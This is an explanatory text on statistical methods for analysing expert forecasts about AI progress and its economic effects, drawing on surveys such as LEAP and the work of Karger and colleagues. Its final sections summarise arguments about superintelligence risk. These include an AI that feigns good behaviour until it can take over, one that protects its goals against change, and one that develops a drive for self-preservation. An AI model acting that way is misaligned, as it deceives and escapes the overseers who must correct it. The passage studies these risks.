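3. They pool the curves by repeatedly picking an expert at random, with some experts weighted more heavily to match the population sampled, and drawing an outcome from that expert's curve.
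4. They apply the law of total variance to the pooled distribution.

This method preserves disagreement, but it may not give the most accurate forecast. In a review of methods for combining expert predictions, McAndrew and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate goal from representing experts' collective uncertainty.

The split varies by question and by how far ahead experts are looking:

| Question | Year | Within-expert uncertainty | Disagreement |
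|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered | 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered | 2040 | 48% | 52% |

Experts can become less sure even as uncertainty's share of the pooled variance falls, because disagreement between them can grow faster. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. Within-expert uncertainty rose from about 4.6 points to about 16, and disagreement between experts from about 3.4 to about 15.

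The report on LEAP also gives two ranges that can be compared without fitting curves. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, while the median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. These ranges are almost equally wide, which supports the nearly even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty.

For a yes-or-no event, each expert gives only a probability. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

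This spread would produce a low disagreement share, even though it looks like strong disagreement. Suppose four equal groups had answered 20%, 45%, 70% and 90%, which fits those quartiles. The mean probability is 56%, so the total variance is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.25. The variance of the four probabilities is 0.07, so disagreement makes up only 28% of the total. The rest is within-expert uncertainty, because even an expert who says 70% is still quite unsure whether the event will happen. Disagreement shares for yes-or-no questions are therefore not comparable with those for quantities.

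### Forecasting the economic effects of AI

The same law can also help show what experts disagree about. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants also estimated the probability of each scenario.

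Forecasts varied much less between groups than within them. Every group's median forecast for economic growth in 2030 was about 2.5% a year. The groups differed more about 2050 under rapid progress, where the median was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among "AI experts" (people working at AI companies or on AI policy). But the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%. For growth in 2050 without a fixed scenario, the pooled variance was 4.7 for economists, 5.2 for AI experts and 5.0 for both together. If the two groups' averages had been far apart, the combined variance would have been well above either group's own.

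#### Deriving the four parts

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether economists disagree about how fast AI will advance or about what capable AI will do to the economy. They had full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out each person's implied forecast for the merged one. Let p be the person's probability of rapid progress, m and v the overall mean and variance, m₁ and v₁ those under rapid progress, and m₀ and v₀ those without it. Then:

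- m = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀
- v = p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₀ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²

Everything except m₀ and v₀ is known, so the equations can be solved for both. Sometimes v₀ comes out negative, which is impossible. This would happen if someone gave rapid progress a 40% chance and expected 6% growth if it occurred, but had an overall forecast of 2.5% with an 80% range of only 1% to 4%. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers. According to the main text, these made up 11–21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question. An appendix table instead lists 6–16% for economists, and up to 42% for the public.

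In the decomposition, R is 1 if progress is rapid and 0 otherwise. The law first separates variance within a scenario from variance between scenarios, and then divides each of these into a part within experts and a part between them:

| Part | Formula | Share for economists' 2030 growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | E[V(Y \| R, I)] | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | E[V(E[Y \| R, I] \| R)] | 16.1% |
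| Uncertainty about pace | E[V(E[Y \| R] \| I)] | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about pace | V(E[E[Y \| R] \| I]) | 0.3% |

Disagreement about pace equals D² times the variance of the experts' probabilities of rapid progress, where D is the difference between the pooled mean outcomes with and without rapid progress.

The appendix applies the method to two hypothetical forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Each pooled mean gives more weight to the forecaster who thinks that scenario more likely. The pooled means are 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, so the difference between them, D, is 5.36. The variance of the two probabilities is 0.0225, and multiplying it by D² gives 0.65 for disagreement about pace, or 11% of the total variance of 6.05. Disagreement about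 effects accounts for only 3%. The method can therefore attribute most disagreement to pace when the forecasts justify it.

#### The shares by outcome

The economists' forecasts gave the opposite result for every outcome (shares in percent):

| Outcome | Year | Uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
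| | 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Labour force participation | 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| | 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Median household income | 2030 | 92.8 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | 2050 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unemployment | 2030 | 81.0 | 15.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| | 2050 | 73.7 | 25.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 2030 | 80.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| | 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

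Almost all of the disagreement is about effects, but most of the variance in every row is individual economists' uncertainty. The AI experts were an exception on labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 62% of the variance.

Economists disagreed about pace. A quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it at least 20%. This disagreement had little influence on the growth forecasts because economists on average expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it would not happen, disagreement about pace would have contributed a variance of only about 0.24, compared with the 0.36 contributed by disagreement about effects.

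### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought people disagreed mainly about the future rate of AI progress, and less about AI's present economic impact, the speed of adoption, or how well AI services can replace human ones.

The LEAP panel's answers to a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026 provide some evidence for their view. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main sample, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both samples. If beliefs about pace were the main influence on growth forecasts, LEAP's economists should have expected noticeably more growth.

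But the two conclusions concern different people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites published estimates that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade, and traces the differences to three assumptions. No group in Karger and colleagues' survey had a median near 30%, even under rapid progress. They concede that their sample may miss the most extreme views in the industry, and that participants may have stayed too close to the historical figures they were shown. Their result is probably the better guide to why economists differ from one another, but it can't show why economists differ from someone who expects 30% growth, and Cunningham could still be right about that.

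### What can distort the shares

LEAP's three percentiles leave half of each expert's probability outside the range the expert gave, and the fitted curve determines how that half is distributed. Suppose one expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 5, 10 and 15, and another's are 25, 30 and 35. All the curves below match those six numbers exactly.

| Shape of each expert's curve | Within | Between | Disagreement share |
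|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with hard limits | 33 | 100 | 75% |
| Bell curve | 55 | 100 | 65% |
| Sharp peak and long tails | 104 | 100 | 49% |

Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles, as Karger and colleagues did, reduces the problem. The long-tailed curve then has about 1.5 times the variance of the flat one instead of three times. LEAP's 51% could easily be several points higher or lower with other curves, so it's safer to say the two parts are similar in size than to say disagreement is slightly larger.

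**Tails and changing membership.** Like the standard deviation, the shares can depend heavily on one expert. If everyone on the invented panel had a standard deviation of 20 years, disagreement would make up 55% of the variance, or 42% without the expert who said 2100. If that expert stayed and one of the twelve had a standard deviation of 100 years instead, disagreement's share would be 29%. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, warns that pooled uncertainty can appear to change merely because an outlier or a very unsure forecaster joins or leaves. A standing panel should therefore also calculate its trends using only members who answered every time.

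If any expert sees some chance that the event will never happen, the mean and variance of the arrival date are both useless. The analyst can instead apply the decomposition to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, as in the Millennium Prize example, and repeat this for several years.

**Overconfidence.** When experts give ranges that are too narrow, the within-expert part is too small and the disagreement share is too large. If the ministry's two experts report standard deviations of 5 but their past errors suggest 10, the disagreement share should be 50%, not 80%. Rich and Tracy cite evidence of overconfidence among professional forecasters in Europe and the United States, although one study found that American forecasters were underconfident over short periods. LEAP's true disagreement share could therefore be below 51%. Within-person uncertainty explained only 37% of the variation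 among the public, but without a record of accuracy, nobody can tell how much of the difference from the experts is due to overconfidence.

Experts may interpret the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario combines research, programming and robotics. If two economists agree about the effects of any given AI system, but one imagines AI that barely qualifies as rapid and the other imagines something far beyond it, their forecasts will differ. The decomposition will count this as disagreement about effects, although it comes from the different AI they imagined. Karger and colleagues think this happened only to a limited extent, because participants who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. But even if they departed in the same direction, participants may have imagined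 AI of different strengths.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because disagreement about which of the two is more likely also counts as disagreement about effects. Economists disagreed widely on this, with the middle half giving the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for 2030 under the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points. By a rough calculation from these figures, reclassifying this disagreement would shift less than two percentage points of the total variance from effects to pace, so the main result holds.

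Experts can also interpret LEAP's questions differently. On the Millennium Prize question, experts with high forecasts tended to read "substantially assist" broadly and those with low forecasts narrowly, so part of the gap between 30% and 81% may exist because they were forecasting different events. LEAP's researchers excluded another question, about AI in school classrooms, from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

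## Comparing groups of experts

A popular explanation for disagreement about AI is profession: company staff expect advanced AI soon, academics expect it late, and economists doubt that it will change much. A stakeholder-group analysis tests such an explanation on a survey's own answers. The analyst should:

1. Fix the groups before seeing any answers, including a rule for people who fit into two of them. Someone who tries employer, age, region and subject in turn will probably find a difference somewhere by chance.
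2. Plot every answer, group by group.
3. Compare the groups with a rank test, which uses only the order of the answers, so that a single answer of 3000 can't decide the result.
4. Report how large the difference is, since a very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Count how many members of each group belong to each camp.

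Membership in the groups should also not depend on the opinion under study. Müller and Bostrom compared people committed to building AGI with a conference audience often critical of claims of easy progress, so some of the difference between the groups' medians comes from how the groups formed.

For the fifth step, many analysts use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups really gave the same answers. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with 5% × k divided by the number of tests. The analyst then treats as significant the largest p-value that passes and every smaller one. In *Whose readiness counts?*, Wang (2026) used this correction on ratings by 982 members of the public, who judged how well prepared communities are for 17 uses of AI and robotics.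 Wang also tested whether the differences between professional backgrounds vary by field of use, and warns that finding no evidence of this wouldn't show that the differences are the same in every field.

### The invented panel by employer

| Years | Laboratory staff | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2034 | ●●●● | ●● |
| 2035–2044 | | |
| 2045–2054 | | |
| 2055–2064 | ●● | ● |
| 2065–2074 | | ● |
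| 2075–2084 | | ● |
| 2085–2094 | | |
| 2095–2104 | | ● |

The median is 2030.5 for the laboratory staff and 2062.5 for the academics, a gap of 32 years. The medians alone do not show that a third of each group agrees with the majority of the other.

The Mann–Whitney test, a common rank test, compares every academic with every laboratory expert. The academic gives the later date in 29 of the 36 pairs, the laboratory expert does in 5, and the dates are equal in 2. Cliff's delta measures the size of the difference. It is the first count minus the second, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (29 − 5) / 36, or 0.67. It would be 0 if neither group tended to give later dates and 1 if every academic gave a later date than every laboratory expert.

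If employer made no difference, every way of dividing the twelve answers into two groups of six would be equally likely. Of these 924 ways, 56 (6%) produce a delta at least as far from zero as the observed one. This is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the panel provides weak evidence that academics give later dates.

There is even less evidence that the experts' camps are related to their employers. Four of the six laboratory staff are in the early camp, compared with two of the six academics, and more than half of the 924 ways to divide the twelve experts into two groups of six would be at least as uneven. Someone who guessed each expert's camp from their employer would be wrong about four of the twelve. By the law of total variance, the difference between the groups' means accounts for 23% of the variance in the dates, and disagreement within the groups accounts for the rest.

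Reclassifying a few people can change this result substantially. Suppose the academics who said 2030 and 2032 also advise an AI company, and the analyst moves them to the laboratory group. All four remaining academics would then be in the late camp, and Cliff's delta would rise to 0.97. An analyst who made this decision after seeing the answers could make the panel appear to split cleanly between industry and universities when it doesn't.

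Many AI researchers hold two posts or move between posts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* classifies people by the main affiliation they give when they enrol, so someone found through academic papers who now works at a laboratory counts as industry. This rule is clear, but it treats a professor who joined a company last month like someone who has spent a career there. An analyst with a large sample can instead record every affiliation and estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant.

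### How the invitation list changes the median

Counting every academic on the invented panel twice moves the pooled median from 2043.5 to 2057.5, while counting every laboratory expert twice moves it to 2031.5. Two surveys that differed only in this way would have medians 26 years apart, even with identical individual forecasts. The mean would range only from 2046 to 2053. The median is so sensitive here because it falls in the gap between the camps' forecasts.

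Response rates can differ enough between groups to matter. Of the 1,640 industry staff on LEAP's sampling lists, 57 took part (3%), compared with 96 of 881 policy researchers (11%). Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people first invited but only 8% of respondents in the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement about directing resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. This group includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

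LEAP's researchers used raking, which adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the invited population on one trait after another. After raking, 12% of the weighted sample had ties to effective altruism and 16% worked at top laboratories. The typical forecast did not change, and the largest change in any expert forecast was 0.38 standard deviations.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended with 121. Their economists were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' forecasts by experience and region. This changed the long-range forecasts of labour force participation by moderate to large amounts, though even these changes were small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. Reweighting can only correct for recorded traits. If the laboratory staff who declined were the ones who expect AI soonest,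 giving more weight to the colleagues who took part would not recover that view.

The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each group. LEAP weights its four expert groups equally, so its 68 economists have about as much influence in total as its 119 policy researchers. Weighting each respondent equally would give the most influence to whichever group was easiest to recruit. But equal group weights depend on how the organisers define the groups. If they split economists into labour economists and growth economists, economists' share of the total weight would rise from a quarter to two-fifths without any new respondents.

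A survey meant to describe AI researchers should weight groups by their size in the field. Equal weights make more sense for a ministry that doesn't know which profession to trust. Either way, a report should give each group's median and number of respondents, so that readers can see how a different weighting would affect the result.

### LEAP's groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. It compares the groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower answer clearly means faster AI progress. These forecasts came from only 14 questions, most of which asked about several years or percentiles.

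The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Across the six pairs of groups, there were 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be surprisingly high, but the same people answered related questions, so their differences tend to appear together. The researchers conclude that the four groups largely predict similar futures.

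Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed. They did not differ significantly on 69% of the forecasts, and where they did, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to make 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. However, superforecasters expected more progress on new drugs, predicting that 45% of sales in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered, compared with 25% among experts.

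The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. The median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the median expert. For new drugs, the public's median was higher than the experts' for 2027 but lower for 2040. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the public's lower forecasts. Among 832 people whose accuracy on earlier questions was known, the more accurate half did not consistently expect more or less progress than the other half.

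A group's position can change over time. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. The panelists also repeated an earlier forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered, a change in membership can't explain why the gap between the groups roughly halved.

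### Whether small differences mean that groups don't matter

The percentages of significant differences are not comparable across LEAP's groups, because small differences are easier to detect in large groups. The table gives the smallest Cliff's delta that would be significant in each comparison.

| Comparison | People | Forecasts with no significant difference | Average delta | Smallest significant delta |
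|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and the public | 339 and 1,400 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Experts and superforecasters | 339 and 60 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Computer scientists and economists | 76 and 68 | 92% (all pairs of expert groups) | not given | 0.19 |

(The last column is a rough calculation from the size of the whole panel. Fewer people answered each survey, so the true limits are slightly higher.)

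If economists differed from computer scientists as much as the public differs from experts on average, a test with groups of this size would miss the difference more often than not. LEAP's researchers acknowledge that comparisons between expert groups have less statistical power. They could increase it by giving each expert a single score for how fast they expect progress to be across all the questions, then comparing the groups on that score. For now, LEAP is good evidence against a large divide between the professions but weak evidence against a modest one.

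The categories may also be too broad. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If staff at those companies expect much faster progress than other industry respondents, the industry average would partly hide the difference.

A rank test can also miss a difference in how divided two groups are. If the invented panel were one profession and the comparison panel another, Cliff's delta would be −0.007. An analyst relying on the test would report no difference between a profession split into two camps and one that agrees to within a couple of decades. The plot in the second step would show the contrast.

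Another possibility is that experts disagree mainly within professions. Karger and colleagues also found much more disagreement within groups than between them, as one would expect if people's general outlook on technology mattered more than their job. In that case, adding more economists or engineers to a panel would do little to balance it.

Groups with similar forecasts may want different policies. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist and the median member of the public gave almost the same forecast for economic growth in 2030. But 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. An analysis limited to forecasts would have missed this difference, which was the largest between the two groups on any of the six policies in the survey.

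### Company leaders and surveyed experts

The largest gap that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes is between its experts and the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

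The median LEAP expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030. That is less than the 6.8% growth implied by the recent trend, but it is very far from mass replacement. In spring 2026 the panel's median year for AGI was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

These figures don't come from the same questions. The leaders spoke in interviews and online posts, mostly without giving probabilities, and each used their own idea of human-level AI. LEAP's researchers say they cannot directly compare these statements with their questions. The comparison is also between four prominent individuals and the median of a large panel, which may well include people who expect progress just as fast. It would be fairer to ask the leaders the panel's questions, or to compare the panel's 20 employees of leading companies with the rest of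 the panel.

Leaders of AI companies benefit commercially when people believe their products will soon be enormously valuable, because this helps them attract investors and staff. They also see unreleased models and internal results that most academics don't. Both could lead them to forecast earlier dates than academics do, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the leaders are exaggerating or better informed. Other experts may have commercial interests too, since employees may own shares and academics may advise companies. Researchers can include survey questions about these interests, then compare the forecasts of people in similar jobs with and without them.

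Experts' forecasting record gives some reason to doubt the panel's caution. In an earlier forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Both results are reasons not to treat the panel's median as the neutral position, though neither supports the leaders' much earlier dates for AGI.

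### Region, seniority and safety work

AI Impacts found its most striking group difference in its 2016 survey. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. In the 2023 survey the gap was 11 years, but that figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, so the two surveys don't show how much the difference shrank.

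Comparisons of experts by region depend on whether region means where they live or where they come from. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public. Of the researchers, 18% lived in Asia but 49% came from there, while 45% lived in North America but 15% came from there. Many of them would therefore be in different groups under the two definitions.

Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest a different pattern from AI Impacts' survey data. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes widespread scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and making money. Several interviewees reported similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. The researchers call the evidence speculative.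 The interviews may not contradict the survey, since someone can expect HLMI fairly soon and still doubt that it will rapidly improve itself, and many people with Asian degrees work elsewhere.

Seniority is hard to separate from other traits. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were older than the average academic, but they also worked mostly on technical AI, and many were in the United States. Any of these differences could explain why they gave later dates than the AGI conference group. To isolate the effect of seniority, an analyst would have to compare senior and junior people in the same field and region.

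Evidence comparing safety researchers with people who work on making AI more capable is also limited. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had 111 respondents, but at most about ten of them worked on AI safety. LEAP's reweighting is an indirect test. Halving the influence of people with ties to effective altruism, many of whom probably work on AI risk, made no meaningful difference to the panel's overall forecasts. Members of that group could still have disagreed with the rest of the panel.

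### Groups of two or three

Delphi panels are often so small that some stakeholder groups have only two or three members. A rank test is useless for comparing groups this small. Six people can be assigned to two groups of three in 20 ways, and in only two of these does one group give all the later dates. The p-value therefore can't fall below 10%, however different the groups are. With two people in each group, it can't fall below 33%.

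Medians of such groups are also unreliable. If only three randomly chosen laboratory experts of the six on the invented panel had replied, their median would have had a one-in-five chance of being 2055, in the late camp. If only three randomly chosen academics had replied as well, the two medians would have had a 32% chance of falling on the same side of the gap, which could make the difference between the groups seem to disappear.

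With slightly larger groups, a survey can detect only very large differences. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). With groups this small, a rank test is significant at the 5% level only if one group's members give the higher answer in at least about 79% of expert-superforecaster pairs. Such a pilot can reveal arguments and badly worded questions, but it can't show that the two groups agree.

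Researchers can merge small groups if they choose which ones to merge before seeing the answers and the members have something relevant in common. Combining company staff with campaigners because each group has two members would hide the difference the researchers wanted to study. Otherwise, it is better to print the individual answers and reasons without calculating a group median, if doing so doesn't identify anyone. Ojanen and colleagues' first round had two respondents from industry, which is enough to report those two people's views but too few to generalize about people in industry.

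## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Comparing groups can show which experts give early dates, but not how their beliefs differ from their colleagues'. To find those differences, an analyst can read the experts' written reasons, ask what would change their forecasts, group the experts by their answers to all the questions, or put their opposing arguments into one model.

### Coding the written reasons

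Coding a rationale means giving it one or more labels from a fixed list, so that an analyst can count the reasons and compare them with the forecasts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, divides the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The same labels would suit a survey of AI timelines, as the invented rationales in the table show.

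| Premise | Rationale | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "I assumed that machines must also do plumbing." | A clearer question |
| Factual | "Chip factories can't expand much before 2040." | Data on chip factories |
| Causal | "Larger models won't learn to plan ahead." | An experiment whose result the two sides predict differently |
| Moral | "No machine should ever hold some of these jobs." | No data, so the report should describe it as a difference in values |

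*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) uses a finer scheme for panels on health and sports training. Three of its seven labels describe conditions an expert attaches to an answer, and the other four describe the basis for the answer: published evidence, experience, practicality or theory. The paper also defines "conditional consensus", in which experts give different ratings but their reasons name the same conditions. For example, two experts may both write that whether AI will do most office work by 2040 depends on regulators, but one rates it very likely and the other very unlikely because they disagree about what regulators will do.

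This category can also hide dissent, because the person coding the rationales can use it to explain away a disagreement. In Speed and Metwally's study, one facilitator coded the rationales and decided which disagreements to reclassify. It is safer to have two people code every rationale without seeing the forecasts, and to report how often they agreed.

In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar collected arguments from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which teams of forecasters summarised their discussions. Those who expected advanced AI early pointed to rapid progress in language models and to milestones reached sooner than predicted. Those who expected it late thought present methods would need a fundamental breakthrough. One team concluded that the main difference was whether people projected the last year or two forward or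 looked back on about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions. This means forecasters can know the same facts and still disagree about which period to learn from.

Some arguments support both sides. One team noted that a war might halt AI research or speed it up through an arms race, so anyone coding the arguments should record each one's direction separately from its topic. The tournament's records mislabel at least two arguments for early arrival as "lower forecasts", probably because a lower forecast means an earlier date on one question and a smaller probability on another.

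### Asking what would change a forecast

Experts may give a reason that has little influence on their forecast. Researchers can test for this with a conditional question, in which experts give one forecast assuming some event happens and another assuming it doesn't. Forecasters call the event a crux if learning its outcome would change people's minds about the larger dispute.

Let p be an expert's probability of an AI catastrophe, q the probability that the event happens, p₁ the probability of catastrophe if it does, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. Consistent answers satisfy:

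p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

If p₁ and p₀ are equal, the event doesn't affect that expert's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster who puts the risk at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, so the question has no value of information for that person.

In the next example, two invented experts consider whether a safety test will find dangerous abilities in an AI system by 2030.

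| | Concerned expert | Sceptical expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (p) | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that the test finds them (q) | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does (p₁) | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't (p₀) | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

A positive result would worry both experts more and widen the gap between them, while a negative result would narrow it. The expected gap after the test is 21.5 points using the concerned expert's 60% probability of a positive result, and 11.5 points using the sceptic's 10%.

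Both experts expect the test to bring them closer only because they predict different results. If they agreed on q, and the concerned expert's estimate stayed higher either way, the average gap after the test would equal today's gap, because each expert's p is already the average of their p₁ and p₀. A survey meant to find cruxes should therefore ask how likely the event is, as well as how much it would matter.

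### Sorting experts by all their answers

A cluster analysis treats each expert's answers as a row of numbers, measures the distance between each pair of rows, and groups the rows that are closest together. Suppose four members of the invented panel also rated three statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Expert's date | Present methods are enough | Chips will run short | The question includes robots |
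|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (laboratory) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2032 (university) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2055 (laboratory) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2075 (university) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A simple way to measure how far apart two experts are is to add up the differences between their ratings. By this measure, the expert who said 2055 is 4 points from each of the early experts and 9 points from the one who said 2075. This expert's date falls in the late camp, but their ratings are much closer to those of the early camp and differ mainly on whether robots count.

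Before grouping experts by their answers, the analyst has to put the answers on comparable scales. Otherwise, date estimates that vary by decades will outweigh every rating. Many clustering methods return as many groups as the analyst requests, even if people's views form a smooth range. One check is to repeat the analysis on random halves of the sample and see whether the same groups appear.

Field's survey of 111 AI professionals, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a related method. Respondents rated nine statements that Field drew from 42 interviews with AI experts. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers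 should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

These are clusters of statements, though, not people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Respondents also mixed the outlooks. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The survey is good evidence that certain beliefs tend to go together but weak evidence that AI experts form two camps.

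### Two experts in one risk model

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, took a published dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and expressed it as different numbers in one model. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that have to occur for it to happen. Here the failure is a global catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across many fields. Six things have to go wrong:

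1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody creates an AI that repeatedly improves itself.
3. Nobody contains it before it can take over the world.
4. Humans fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Catastrophe requires all six steps, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having occurred. For simplicity, Baum and colleagues set steps 1, 2 and 6 to 100%, leaving the three that Bostrom and Goertzel dispute.

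On containment, Bostrom warns that an AI with bad values could behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel replies that such an AI would give itself away first, because keeping up its lies is too hard for an AI less intelligent than the people watching it. On giving an AI its goals, Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is easier to build in than anything like human values. Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard. They also disagree about whether an AI's goals would improve without human help. Bostrom expects an AI to protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, which could resemble ours.

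| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.3 |
| The AI doesn't adopt safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 | |

Baum and colleagues set the weights by judging who has the better argument at each step, and the remaining weight goes to Goertzel. For containment, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51.

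The same calculation gives a probability of 0.55 that humans fail to give the AI safe goals and 0.905 that the AI doesn't adopt them by itself. Multiplying the three figures gives a combined risk of catastrophe of about 0.25.

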